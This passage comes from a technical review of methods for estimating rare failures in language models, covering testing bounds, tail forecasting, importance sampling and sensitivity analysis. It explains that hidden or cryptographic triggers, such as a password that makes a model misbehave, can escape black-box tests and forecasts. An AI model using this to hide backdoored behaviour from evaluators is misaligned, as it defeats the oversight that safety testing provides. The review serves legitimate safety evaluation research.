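Suppose half of real messages include a photograph of a receipt, but only one test message in 10,000 does, and the unsafe chatbot promises a forbidden refund every time a message includes one. Then ε = 0.0001, δ = 0.5 and L = 1. With m = 1,000 tests, (1 − ε)^m is about 0.905, so the expected error is at least 0.125 × 0.905, or about 0.11. The actual risk is zero for the safe chatbot and one half for the unsafe one, yet about 90% of test runs would not show which one the tester has. By the rule of three, the tester needs about 3/ε tests, or 30,000, for a 95% chance of including the trigger at least once.

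As an example of such a gap, Srivastava describes a self-driving car that is tested in little snow and then driven where it snows all winter. A tester who knew where the car would be driven would test it in snow. The bound applies to testers who sample blindly from the wrong distribution, and it assumes that the unsafe model shows no sign of its fault except on the inputs where it fails. It is also a worst case over models constructed for the proof, and Srivastava says it does not imply that ordinary trained models behave this way.

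Testers who choose each input based on earlier replies face a much weaker bound, (εL/4)(1 − mε). With the numbers above, it is about 0.00002, some 5,000 times smaller. The proof spreads the trigger randomly over the input space, so no strategy finds it faster than guessing. But such a trigger is, on average, as rare in deployment as in testing, so missing it barely affects the estimate. Srivastava also shows that, under standard but unproven cryptographic assumptions, there can be a trigger that no outside tester with realistic computing power could find, but that anyone with a secret key could set off at will.

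The paper derives a sufficient number of samples for testers with inside access, but assumes that some of them come from real deployment inputs. A tester who has such inputs doesn't need inside access. Running about 185 of them through the black box and averaging the losses gives the risk to within 0.1 with 95% confidence, by a standard inequality.

### Forecasting from near misses

Counting treats all clean replies alike, although some prompts are much more likely to produce a failure than others. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) account for this difference in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* using a prompt's elicitation probability, which is the chance that a reply to it shows the behaviour. A prompt with an elicitation probability of 1% and one with a probability of one in a billion may both get a harmless reply when tried once. Much of the risk in deployment often comes from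 the few prompts with the highest probabilities, and a larger deployment will include prompts with even higher ones.

The method converts each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that for many distributions the highest scores follow a simple pattern:

ln(share of prompts scoring above ψ) ≈ aψ + b.

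Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test set, then extend the line to find the score that one prompt in n would exceed. Suppose one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10^−6, and one in 1,000 has one above 10^−4. This tenfold increase in the number of prompts cuts the size of the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. Extending the line repeats that cut for each further tenfold increase, giving about 10^−2.7 for one prompt in 10,000 and 10^−1.8 for one in 100,000. The worst of 100,000 prompts is therefore forecast to produce the behaviour about once in 60 tries, compared with about once in 10,000 for the worst of 1,000.

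To check their forecasts, they had a language model write 100,000 prompts asking how to make each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They then measured how likely four Anthropic models were to answer with one particular harmful sentence. From samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts, they forecast how likely the worst prompt among 10,000 to 90,000 was to elicit that sentence. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), compared with 2.4 (a factor of about 250) for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Their forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method. A forecast that is too low may persuade a developer to release an unsafe model.

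The probability of one fixed sentence takes little compute to calculate, but an outside tester often cannot see it, and it leaves out other wordings of the same instructions. In a smaller experiment that needed only black-box access, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 replies to each prompt and counted those containing a keyword that indicated the behaviour. Their forecasts of whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time were right in 75% of cases.

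Like reliability-growth models, the method extends a fitted line beyond the data. Jones and colleagues compared their line with real outcomes, but only for deployments up to a thousand times the size of the test, and most large services are much bigger than that. They also drew the test and deployment prompts from the same source, and say they did not study what happens when the two differ. Even when the sources match, the line can fail if a behaviour has a separate cause. Suppose a model misbehaves only when a prompt contains a certain password. Prompts without the password may come no closer to triggering the behaviour than they would in a safe model, in which case the ten highest scores would contain no trace of it.

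### Sampling rare replies more efficiently

A tester who tries each prompt once can badly misjudge a model that picks its words at random. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five openly available models without trying to bypass their safety training. They first took one reply to each request, choosing the most likely word at every step, and then sampled 10,000 replies at random.

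| Model | Requests with a harmful single reply | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

An automatic judge marked the replies, and even a low error rate adds up over so many samples. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, it would flag at least one reply to about 63% of requests even if the model never misbehaved. The judge probably did better than that on Olmo-3-7B's replies, at least, because that model's figure was low, but some of the increase may still come from false alarms.

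To avoid taking 10,000 samples per request, Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They make an unsafe version of the model by adding a vector to its activations, then sample replies from that version. They weight each harmful reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe version, so a reply that is 10,000 times as likely from the unsafe version counts as one ten-thousandth of a failure. With 500 samples, the method can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000, and overall it matched plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The comparison figures came from 10,000 plain samples per request, so they cannot be used to check estimates much below one in 10,000. The method can also go wrong if the unsafe version rarely produces the kind of harmful reply that the original model would give. Most estimates would then be too low,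 and an occasional one far too high.

Liu and colleagues sample only from the original model. They generate many replies in parallel, pause at intervals, and group the unfinished replies by how likely each seems to end in the rare event. Replies that seem more likely to do so get more continuations and others get fewer, with weights that keep each group's total probability unchanged. Suppose 100 unfinished replies each carry a weight of 0.01, and only one has begun to discuss a refund. The method might make 50 copies of that one, each with a weight of 0.0002, and keep 50 of the rest. If five of the copies go on to promise a forbidden refund and nothing else does, the estimate is 5 × 0.0002, or one in 1,000. Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is right on average for any grouping, but a poor grouping can still make a single run very inaccurate. They group replies using the model's internal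 representations.

Both methods estimate the risk for one prompt at a time. Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewording of a request could change the probability of a harmful reply by several powers of ten, so an accurate estimate for one wording can be far off for another.

### Estimating the share of inputs that cause a failure

The earlier paper *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) varied the input and made the output deterministic. It tested how often random strings of text would make each of three very small language models, with one, two and four layers, choose a particular next token. The true probabilities lay between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Wu and Hilton measured them with 4.3 billion samples for each model and type of text, then allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs of the model, too few for most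 of the events to appear even once in plain sampling.

Some of Wu and Hilton's methods searched for strings that produced the token, then used importance sampling to correct for the bias the search introduced. The search was guided by the model's gradients, which show how its outputs respond to small changes in the input. Other methods fitted a probability distribution to the model's internal numbers and extended it into the tail, without finding any such string. The search methods were more accurate. Wu and Hilton point out that searching would fail on a model that computes a cryptographic hash, because nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen output. The probability of that output is still easy to work out by treating the hash as random.

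Many of the estimates in Wu and Hilton's comparison were exactly zero, so they adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a real tester would not know. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the test on the same models without this adjustment. The search methods often returned zero for the rarest tokens, while the best of the earlier extrapolation methods tended to overestimate their probabilities. Parulekar and Liu added a method that splits a rare event into a chain of more common ones, much as an event with a probability of one in a billion can be split into nine successive steps with a probability of one in ten each. Its estimates were less biased but more scattered. The new method generally did best when overestimates and underestimates were penalised about equally, and the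 extrapolation method did best when underestimates were penalised much more.

Even the true probabilities in this benchmark are uncertain. An event with a probability of one in a billion should occur about four times in 4.3 billion samples, which gives a relative standard error of 48%. The new method also works on the model's activations and may count some that no real text would produce. Parulekar and Liu do not offer their estimates as safety certification. They tested only models of up to four layers, on strings of independently chosen tokens, and leave realistic prompts and longer replies to future work.

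## Sensitivity analysis and the interactions it misses

From failure counts, the shop can learn how often its chatbot goes wrong, but not which features of a message cause the failures. Sensitivity analysis addresses that question by studying how much a system's output changes when its factors change. According to *The Future of Sensitivity Analysis*, by Razavi, Jakeman and colleagues, it has roots in the statistical design of experiments and took shape in the 1970s and 1980s as computer models became common. Hydrologists, nuclear engineers and economists use it on their models, and most of its methods need only black-box access.

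An example with a known answer shows what each method can detect. Suppose a message to the chatbot has ten on/off factors, such as whether it is in French, whether the order is old and whether the customer attaches a photograph. The chatbot promises a forbidden refund only when all ten are on. Writing 1 for on and 0 for off, the output is

y = x1 × x2 × … × x10,

which is 1 for a forbidden refund and 0 otherwise. Only one of the 1,024 combinations fails.

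### Changing one factor at a time

The simplest measure of sensitivity is the local derivative, ∂y/∂x_i, the rate at which the output changes as one factor moves slightly and the others stay fixed. A switch has no derivative, but the same formula can give the failure rate for ten dials that run from 0 to 1. The derivative for any one dial is then the product of the other nine settings, so it is 0 when every dial is at 0, about 0.002 when every dial is at one half, and 1 when every dial is at 1. Each value describes the sensitivity only at that point.

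One-at-a-time analysis takes larger steps. The tester picks a baseline, changes one factor, records the output, and returns to the baseline before changing the next factor. Ten switches need 11 runs, including the baseline. If the baseline is all-off, the output is 0 in all 11 runs, and every factor appears irrelevant. If the baseline is all-on, the first run fails and turning off any one switch stops the failure, so the same method shows that all ten factors matter. Only 11 of the 1,024 possible baselines reveal the failure: the all-on combination and the ten combinations with just one switch off. Testers tend to start from an ordinary message, in which most unusual features are off.

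When only one factor changes between two runs of a deterministic system, any change in the output must come from that factor. If the effects of on/off factors add up, the 11 runs are enough to predict all 1,024 outputs, but they cannot show whether the effects do add up.

*How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* (Saltelli and Annoni, 2010) makes a geometric argument against one-at-a-time analysis. If three factors are the sides of a cube of side one, with the baseline at its centre, moving one factor by a half in either direction reaches the middle of a face but never a corner. All the points tested this way lie on or inside a sphere of radius one half, which fills π/6 of the cube, or about 52%. With ten factors, the equivalent sphere fills π^5/122,880 of the cube, or 0.25%, so one-at-a-time analysis never tests a point in the other 99.75%.

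Even that overstates the coverage, because the points lie only on a few lines through the centre. But a thousand random points also fill no volume, so unexplored volume is not in itself a fault. The argument matters because the missing region includes every combination in which several factors are far from the baseline together, where interactions are often strongest. With ten factors, each corner is about 1.58 from the centre, more than three times the sphere's radius. The argument does not show that a system behaves unusually in the corners, and an additive system does not, because its factors do not interact.

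### How often published analyses rely on it

*Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false*, a 2019 review by Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, examined the 20 most cited papers on sensitivity analysis of models in each of 19 fields. The reviewers read 324 papers, some of which belonged to several fields, and discarded 44, mostly because they contained no relevant analysis. They judged that 42% of the remaining 280 failed to explore the space of input factors properly.

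The 2017 preprint of the review, by Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, reports that 41% of papers used global methods, which vary factors together or repeat the analysis at many points. Another 34% used one-at-a-time methods, and 25% had an unclear method or no sensitivity analysis. The 42% figure excludes this last group. In medicine, one-at-a-time analyses outnumbered global ones by 30 to 26.

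The reviewers could confirm that a model was linear, and so safe to analyse one factor at a time, in only 7% of cases. Another 61% were clearly nonlinear and the remaining 32% were unclear, so some of the analyses that the review counts as inadequate may have been good enough. *A new sample-based algorithms to compute the total sensitivity index* (Saltelli, Albrecht and colleagues, 2017) reports that an earlier keyword search found only four global analyses per 100 papers in 2014. That figure is probably too low, because the search would miss papers that use a simple global method without naming it.

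Modellers vary one factor at a time partly for convenience. The preprint notes that models crash more often when many factors change at once, and that modellers trust their baseline and prefer to stay close to it. It also gives a more self-serving reason: varying all the factors together may reveal a range of outcomes so wide that the model is of little use to whoever commissioned it.

### One-at-a-time tests of AI systems

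Tests of AI systems can miss interactions in the same way. *M3-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026) put 1,500 questions about photographs to four openly available models. It altered the photographs in five ways, including blur, and the questions in five ways, including typing errors, each at four strengths. Each question therefore had 40 tests that altered either the photograph or the question, and 400 that altered both.

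Qwen2.5-VL answered 540 questions correctly both in their original form and in all 40 single tests. It failed at least one joint test on 155 of them, or 29%. For Qwen3-VL, the figure was 170 out of 658, or 26%. In one case, neither a slight blur nor a few misread letters in the question changed the correct answer, "black", but together they changed it to "brown". The joint tests reused the same altered photographs and questions as the single tests, so a harsher alteration cannot explain the difference. Some of these failures may occur because two small kinds of damage add up until the answer flips, which still counts as an interaction on a pass-or-fail measure.

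Only about 0.5% of the joint tests on these questions failed, so an average score would have looked excellent. When Wan and Wang reran the two Qwen models' failures, about 90% recurred. They checked 71 failures by hand and confirmed 57 (80%), so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain, but the gap is too large to be a marking error.

Of the questions that also passed all 25 tests with both alterations at full strength, 14% still failed another joint test with Qwen2.5-VL and 11% with Qwen3-VL. Wan and Wang also tried covering arrays, which are sets of tests that include every combination of values for any small group of factors. They treated the type and strength of each alteration as four factors, and covered every pair of values in 25 tests. These arrays found 53% to 57% of the vulnerable questions for the Qwen models. Trying the strongest alterations first found 65% to 68%, and starting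 with the combinations that had most often caused other models to fail found about 80%. Many failures depended on a particular setting of all four factors, which an array for pairs may not include. Arrays for larger combinations exist, but *TestifAI* (2026) notes that they require more testing as the combinations grow.

Developers who improve a system one component at a time face a similar problem. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (Levy, Shlomov and Choshen, 2026) studied systems that search a collection of documents before answering, as the shop's chatbot does with its refund policy. Three changes each improved search quality when tested alone, and their separate gains added up to 47%. Together they improved it by only 17%, perhaps because two of the changes did partly the same job. Gains in how well the documents supported the answers came much closer to adding up, so the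 error from adding separate gains depended on the measure used. The system's eight stages allowed 30,720 combinations, and the main experiment covered 167 of them. These were too few to estimate the interactions between every pair of stages, which would have required 232 parameters.

### Morris's elementary effects

In 1991, Max Morris proposed a cheap way to reduce dependence on the baseline, which is to repeat one-at-a-time analysis from many starting points. The elementary effect of factor i at a point x is

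EE_i(x) = [f(x1, …, x_i + Δ, …, xk) − f(x)] / Δ,

where Δ is the size of the step. The tester starts at a random point, changes each of the k factors once in random order without returning to the start, and so obtains k elementary effects from k + 1 runs. Following r such paths takes r(k + 1) runs.

For each factor, the tester then calculates the mean absolute value of the effects, μ*, and the standard deviation of the effects, σ. Taking absolute values prevents positive and negative effects from cancelling out. A large μ* indicates an influential factor. A large σ shows that the factor's effect changes from place to place, either because the factor interacts with others or because its own effect is nonlinear. For a two-position switch, only interactions can produce a large σ, because there is no curve between the two positions.

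In the ten-switch example, a factor has an effect only when the other nine are on, which happens at one point in 512. Its true μ* is therefore about 0.002, and its true σ is 0.044, which is over 20 times as large and clearly indicates interaction. But a tester who follows ten paths, using 110 runs, has only about a 10% chance of passing through the failing combination. If the paths miss it, every measured elementary effect is zero.

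*From screening to quantitative sensitivity analysis. A unified approach* (2011) recommends a variant that returns to its random starting point after each step. This variant gave better results than the original paths, and the tester can later add starting points to estimate the Sobol' total index.

### Sobol' indices

The mathematician Ilya Sobol' set out a method in 1993 that divides the variance of the output among the factors and their interactions. Let all the factors vary at random, independently of one another, and let V(y) be the resulting variance. The first-order index of factor i is

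S_i = V(E(y | x_i)) / V(y).

Here E(y | x_i) is the average output for a given value of x_i, with the other factors still varying. S_i is the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if the tester could fix x_i. The total index is

S_Ti = E(V(y | x_~i)) / V(y),

where x_~i means every factor except x_i. It is the share of the variance that would remain, on average, if the tester fixed all the other factors and let only x_i vary.

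A factor's total index includes its interactions with other factors, which its first-order index leaves out. With three factors, the variance splits into seven shares that add up to 1: one for each factor alone, one for each pair, and one for all three together. The total index of the first factor is the sum of the four shares that involve it, S_T1 = S_1 + S_12 + S_13 + S_123. With k factors there are 2^k − 1 shares, so testers rarely estimate them all, but the k first-order and k total indices give a usable summary. If the two indices are equal for every factor, the system is additive. A tester can ignore a factor whose total index is zero, within the range sampled. A low first-order index is not enough, because the factor may still act through interactions.

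The chatbot makes forbidden promises in reply to 40% of French messages about old orders and to no other messages. If half of all messages are French, the rest are English, and half of each group concern old orders, the average rate is 20% for French messages and zero for English ones. S_i is then 1/3 for language and 1/3 for the age of the order, and their interaction accounts for the remaining 1/3 of the variance, so each total index is 2/3. One-at-a-time analysis starting from an English message about a new order would have found no effect, because changing only the language or only the age of the order leaves the rate at zero.

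To estimate the indices, a tester draws two lists, A and B, each with N random settings of all k factors. For each factor i, the tester makes a copy of list A in which only the values of factor i come from list B. Any difference in output between a row of A and the same row of the copy must come from factor i. Half the average squared difference, divided by V(y), estimates S_Ti. According to Saltelli, Albrecht and colleagues, this design needs N(k + 1) runs. If the tester also runs list B, they can estimate the first-order indices, because a row of B and the matching row of the copy share only the value of factor i. The total is then N(k + 2) runs, or 12,000 for ten factors and N = 1,000. *SSRCA* (2025) cites rough estimates of ten runs per factor for Morris's method and 1,000 for Sobol' indices.

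### Ten switches, then thirty

Suppose each of the ten switches is on half the time, independently of the others. The chance of failure is 1/1,024, and V(y) is 1/1,024 × 1,023/1,024, or 1,023/1,048,576. When a given switch is on, the average output is 1/512, and when it is off, the average is zero. The variance of those two averages is 1/1,048,576, so

S_i = 1/1,023 ≈ 0.001.

A switch makes a difference only when the other nine are on, which has a chance of 1/512. The output then has a variance of 1/4, so the average remaining variance is 1/2,048, and

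S_Ti = 512/1,023 ≈ 0.50.

Each of the 1,023 terms in the decomposition has the same share of the variance, so the ten first-order indices add up to about 1% and interactions account for the other 99%. A tester who looked at all ten factors and all 45 pairs would account for only 5.4% of the variance. The true indices therefore describe the system well, since they show that every factor matters but has little effect alone.

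Estimates are less reliable. A thousand random tests have about a 62% chance of including the failure at least once. In the full Sobol' design with N = 1,000, each factor's total index is estimated from a thousand differences, of which only about one is expected to be non-zero. For any given factor, there is a 38% chance that all the differences are zero, which makes the estimate zero despite the 12,000 runs. In this small example, the tester would do better to try all 1,024 combinations.

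That option disappears when the failure requires 30 switches to be on at once. The true total indices are still about 0.50, but only one combination in 1.07 billion now triggers the failure. A tester who runs a million random tests has a 99.9% chance of seeing no failure. Every output is then zero, so the estimated variance is zero and the formulas divide zero by zero. The estimated indices contain no sign of the failure because they only summarise the outputs the tester has seen. By the rule of three, the tester would need about 3.2 billion tests for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

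A real system's output usually varies for other reasons too, which can hide a rare failure even when the indices are computed exactly. Suppose the tester scores harm as 1 for a forbidden refund and 0.1 for a curt reply, and the chatbot is curt whenever a thirty-first switch is on. Curtness then accounts for nearly all the variance. The total index for each of the other 30 switches falls from 0.50 to about 0.0000002, so any sensible tester would dismiss those switches.

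### Indices depend on the assumed distribution

Global methods can find interactions only within the range the tester samples, and they weight what they find by how often the tester assumes each input occurs. In the ten-switch example, the rule is the same in every row of the table, and only the assumed chance that each switch is on changes.

| Chance that each switch is on | Chance of failure | S_i | S_Ti | Share of variance from interactions |
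|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 10 billion | about 10^−9 | 0.90 | nearly 100% |
| 50% | 1 in 1,024 | 0.001 | 0.50 | 99% |
| 90% | 35% | 0.06 | 0.15 | 41% |

The claim that interactions cause 99% of the variance therefore depends on both the system and the distribution of test inputs. If the tester always keeps one switch off, perhaps because nobody thought to vary it, every output is zero and all the indices are undefined. Tests that use the wrong distribution may also rank the factors incorrectly for the messages customers send.

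*Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) points out that Sobol' indices also require independent factors and a single number as the output. Factors in real inputs are often correlated, meaning that they tend to occur together. This is different from interacting, because it doesn't depend on what the system does with them. Razavi and colleagues warn that ignoring correlation can heavily bias a sensitivity analysis or even make its results false.

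Suppose every French message quotes prices in euros, every English message quotes them in pounds, and the chatbot's errors depend only on language. The first-order index for currency is 1, even though the chatbot ignores currency, because knowing the currency is enough to know the language. The first-order index for language is also 1, but its total index is 0, because the language cannot vary once the tester fixes the currency. If the factors were independent, a factor's first-order index could never exceed its total index.

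Testers can avoid this by varying the factors independently, but that changes the distribution and can make a common failure look very rare. If a common cause, such as a holiday sale, turns on all 30 switches together in 1% of real messages, customers will encounter the failure every day. A tester who sets the switches independently would expect it once in a billion messages.

### Explanation as sensitivity analysis

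Machine-learning researchers have developed many of the same methods under other names. In *Bridging the Gap Between Machine Learning and Sensitivity Analysis*, Scholbeck, Moosbauer and colleagues (2023) argue that explaining a machine-learning model is a form of sensitivity analysis. They describe machine learning as a chain of functions, in which one turns data and settings into a trained model and another turns the model into an explanation. Explanation methods that query a model change some of its inputs and summarise how its outputs respond, as sensitivity analysis does.

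Methods of sensitivity analysis have been invented more than once. The decomposition behind Sobol' indices dates to Wassily Hoeffding's work in 1948, and machine-learning researchers later redeveloped the approach as partial dependence, which averages a model's predictions over all features except those of interest. Comparing two configurations of a learning algorithm by switching one setting after another is very close to one-at-a-time analysis.

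The argument is convincing for methods that only query a model, including those based on Shapley values, which divide a prediction among its input features. It also implies that such explanations have the same blind spots, so if the tester's queries never turn on all ten switches at once, no summary of the replies can reveal the failure. But the argument does not extend to identifying a system's mechanism, because all systems with the same input-output table have the same sensitivities. Scholbeck and colleagues do not claim to cover every kind of interpretation, and they distinguish what changes a model's prediction from what causes the real outcome.

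When testers query a model with combinations of features that were rare or absent in its training data, the replies accurately show how the model behaves but may not correspond to anything in the world. An analyst using a model to learn about hospital patients therefore has good reason to avoid such inputs, but a tester looking for dangerous behaviour has less reason to, since an attacker can send any combination the system accepts.

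### Choosing factors for text

Unlike a climate model, a message to a chatbot has no ready-made list of numerical parameters, so the tester has to invent the factors, and the analysis can only reveal effects of the factors chosen. One approach is to write optional phrases and include or omit each one. *Are LLMs Vulnerable to Preference-Undermining Attacks (PUA)?* (2026) does this with four manipulative styles, such as insulting the model or making approval conditional. It also switches between two system instructions, and it tests all 32 combinations. Its analysis can detect any interaction among these five factors, but only in the wordings that the researchers wrote.

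Another approach is to measure properties of existing text. *A Mechanism and Optimization Study on the Impact of Information Density* (2026) applied Morris's method and then Sobol' indices to two models that pick out names in social-media posts and similar text. Both methods ranked information density as the most important property of the text. However, properties of ordinary writing are seldom independent, and changing a sentence's density also changes other things about it. *Beyond Importance* (2026) applies Sobol' indices to components inside a language model, which avoids the problem of dividing up text but requires white-box access.

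Sensitivity analysis also requires scoring the output as a number, and the choice of score can greatly change the results. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) divided the variance in creative answers among the prompt, the choice of model and chance. The prompt accounted for 36% of the variance in originality but only 4% of the variance in fluency. Chance, meaning differences between repeated answers from the same model to the same prompt, accounted for 11% of the variance in originality and 34% in fluency. A tester who takes one reply per prompt would mistake some of that random variation for an effect of the wording.

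Such studies often use analysis of variance, an older relative of Sobol's method, and they differ in which interactions they allow for. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) assumes that factors interact only in pairs. That may be reasonable for a few broad factors such as the model and the test question, but in the ten-switch system it would leave out about 95% of the variance. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026) measured how changes to a rating scale affect the scores that language models give to texts, and found that interactions of three or four factors accounted for 6% of the variance on one measure and 10% on another. In *ReasonBENCH* (2025), about a quarter of the variance in scores on reasoning tests was unexplained by any factor the researchers could observe, including the task, the question, the system, repeated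 runs and the length of the reasoning.

### Interactions among words

Testers can also treat every word as a factor. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) changes one token of a prompt slightly and measures how the distribution of replies shifts, which is a one-at-a-time analysis around that prompt. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, found that small edits could greatly alter the interactions among the parts of a prompt even when the model's output stayed the same, so comparing only the final answers can miss these changes.

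A 100-word prompt has 2^100 subsets of words, so finding interactions among its words requires assumptions. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) blanks out random sets of words, records how the model's score for its original answer changes, fits a set of decision trees to the results, and extracts the interactions from the trees. An earlier method needed about 20,000 runs to find interactions of up to five words in a 100-word input. ProxySPEX is about as accurate with a tenth as many runs.

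The savings depend on three regularities: few interactions matter, most of those involve few words, and a large interaction usually contains smaller ones that also matter. Butler and colleagues tested the third on 20 samples of film reviews and captioned images. When they dropped one word or image patch from an important interaction, the remaining interaction was also important more than 80% of the time. This is good evidence about ordinary inputs, but a hidden trigger need not follow the pattern. The ten-switch failure spreads its variance evenly over 1,023 terms, so no small set of them describes it. If a trigger needs 30 particular words, blanking out half the words at random leaves all 30 in place about once in a billion tries.

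Once a tester has a prompt that sets off the failure, one-at-a-time analysis becomes useful again. For a 100-word prompt, removing each word in turn takes 101 runs, including one with the full prompt. If the system is deterministic and fails exactly when all 30 trigger words are present, only removing one of those words stops the failure, so the runs identify the whole trigger.

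## Sensitivity analysis one region or one sub-model at a time

Piecewise sensitivity analysis estimates sensitivities separately for each region of the input space or for each sub-model. It lies between a Sobol' index, which averages a factor's influence over all the messages a tester samples, and removing words one at a time, which measures their influence on a single prompt. The term has no settled definition. *Sensitivity Analysis*, an introductory online guide, divides methods only into local and global, and work that fits the description given here usually goes by other names, such as regional or subinterval analysis.

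### Dividing the input space into regions

Suppose the shop's router sends the shorter half of messages to a fast language model and the longer half to a slower one. A tester wants to know how a threat of legal action affects the rate of forbidden refunds.

| Messages | Rate without a threat | Rate with a threat | Effect of the threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short (fast model) | 2% | 6% | +4 points |
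| Long (slow model) | 6% | 2% | −4 points |
| All | 4% | 4% | 0 |

Averaged over all messages, a threat has no effect, and its first-order Sobol' index is zero. Its total index is 1, so a full Sobol' analysis would show that threats interact with message length, but not that they make the fast model worse and the slow model better.

In a regional analysis, the tester first divides the inputs into regions, here short and long messages. They then sample each region, say with 1,000 messages that contain a threat and 1,000 that do not. From these samples they estimate the threat's effect in each region, to within about 1.7 percentage points. Finally, they compare the regions. The two effects differ by 8 points, with a margin of about 2.4, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

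The choice of partition matters most. Ten yes-or-no features define 1,024 regions, and testing all of them this thoroughly would take about two million messages. Testers can instead search the replies they already have for a partition into regions where the effects differ. They then need new messages to confirm it, because about five of every 100 irrelevant partitions would show a difference by chance at the usual 5% significance level.

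### How regions create interactions

A piecewise-defined function follows different rules in different regions of its input space. Borgonovo, Plischke and Rabitti (2021), in *Interactions and computer experiments*, show that such a function can have interactions even if the factors simply add up within every region. One of their examples has two factors, each between −1 and 1:

g(x1, x2) = sin x1 + sin x2 if x1 < 0,
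g(x1, x2) = sin x1 + sin 2x2 if x1 ≥ 0.

Suppose both factors move from −1/2 to 3/4.

| Point (x1, x2) | Output | Change from the start |
|---|---|---|
| (−1/2, −1/2) | −0.959 | |
| (3/4, −1/2) | −0.160 | 0.799 |
| (−1/2, 3/4) | 0.202 | 1.161 |
| (3/4, 3/4) | 1.679 | 2.638 |

The separate changes add up to 1.960, but the joint change is 2.638, so the interaction is 0.678. (The figures printed in the paper differ, but these follow from its formula.) The interaction arises because x1 also determines which rule applies to x2. Moving x2 from −1/2 to 3/4 adds 1.161 under the first rule and 1.839 under the second.

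Some interactions disappear when the analyst measures the output on another scale. For instance, x1 and x2 interact in y = e^(x1 + x2), but taking the logarithm gives ln y = x1 + x2, which is additive. No such rescaling removes the interaction in the example above, where raising x2 from 0.8 to 1 increases the output when x1 is negative and decreases it when x1 is positive. In an additive function, a given change in x2 has the same effect whatever the value of x1. A rescaling that preserves or reverses the order of the outputs would still leave these two effects with opposite signs.

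Borgonovo and colleagues' theorem that no rescaling can make a piecewise-defined function of more than two factors additive is too strong as printed. The function |x1| + x2 + x3 follows different rules for positive and negative x1, but it is already additive. A switch that only doubles a positive output also does not prevent additivity after rescaling, because taking logarithms turns the doubling into an added constant. The conclusion holds whenever crossing a boundary reverses the effect of another factor, as it does for the shop's legal threats.

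In another of their examples, the function follows a different linear rule in each of three regions and contains no products of factors. A linear regression on its outputs explains about three quarters of the variance. Adding squares, cubes and products raises that to about 90%, and every product term is statistically significant. An analyst could easily conclude that the system multiplies its factors together, but the slopes are constant within each region, which they would not be if it did.

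| Region | Share of the input space | Slope for x1 | Slope for x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper right | 32% | 4 | 2 |
| Left | 36% | −6 | 6 |
| Lower right | 32% | 4 | −2 |
| Average | | 0.45 | 2.13 |

By average slope, x2 appears to matter almost five times as much as x1, although x1 is at least as steep in every region. Averaging the absolute slopes, as Morris's μ* does, gives 4.7 for x1 and 3.4 for x2. This ranks the factors correctly but does not show that both effects change sign.

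### Why no single method identifies the mechanism

Borgonovo and colleagues compare methods at three scales: derivatives at a point, finite changes between two points, and averages over the whole input space. They conclude that none can always identify the source of an interaction.

Two simple rules for a system with five dials illustrate the problem. Each dial runs from 0 to 1 and counts as on from 0.5 upwards. Under the AND rule, the system fails only if all five are on, like a smaller version of the ten-switch chatbot. Under the OR rule, it fails if any of them is on. Derivatives are zero almost everywhere under both rules, so they give no information about either. Sobol' indices show strong interactions but are identical for the two rules. Moving dials from 0.4 to 0.6 distinguishes the rules, because one dial is enough to cause a failure under OR, while all five have to move under AND.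 But moving them from 0.3 to 0.4 would have no effect under either rule.

Averages can also make a system look more additive than it is for a particular change. In a population model of desert tortoises, first-order Sobol' indices accounted for about 97% of the variance in how long the population survived. But when Borgonovo and colleagues added 20 animals to each of the eight size classes, interactions had a substantial effect for seven of the classes.

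They also describe a way to look for interactions between two chosen points. The tester changes each factor alone from the starting point, then changes each factor back alone from the end point. With n factors, this takes only 2n + 2 runs. If a factor has a different effect at the two ends, it interacts with at least one other factor. For the ten-switch chatbot, 22 runs between all-off and all-on would reveal the interactions, but the tester would already need to know which combination fails.

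Borgonovo and colleagues used this method on an optimisation program with 23,541 coefficients. The analysis took 47,084 runs and about 14 hours. For any one plan, the program's result is a sum over the coefficients they varied. They still found interactions, because changing the coefficients can change which plan is best, and each plan has its own sum.

Testers can get some regional information from a Sobol' analysis without further runs if they have already run the combinations needed for pairs of factors. The usual calculation squares each interaction and averages the squares, which discards the signs and locations. Borgonovo and colleagues keep both. For each of the largest interactions, they draw a line between the two points where it occurred and colour the line by the interaction's sign. If the positive and negative lines fall in different parts of the plot, the tester has a candidate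 boundary.

### Subintervals and neighbourhoods

Ochnio and de Angelis (2025), in *Subinterval Sensitivity for High Dimensional Models*, divide the range of one factor into slices and ask how much the possible outputs narrow in each slice. Their index for factor i is

S_i = 1 − (Σ w_n R_n) / (w R),

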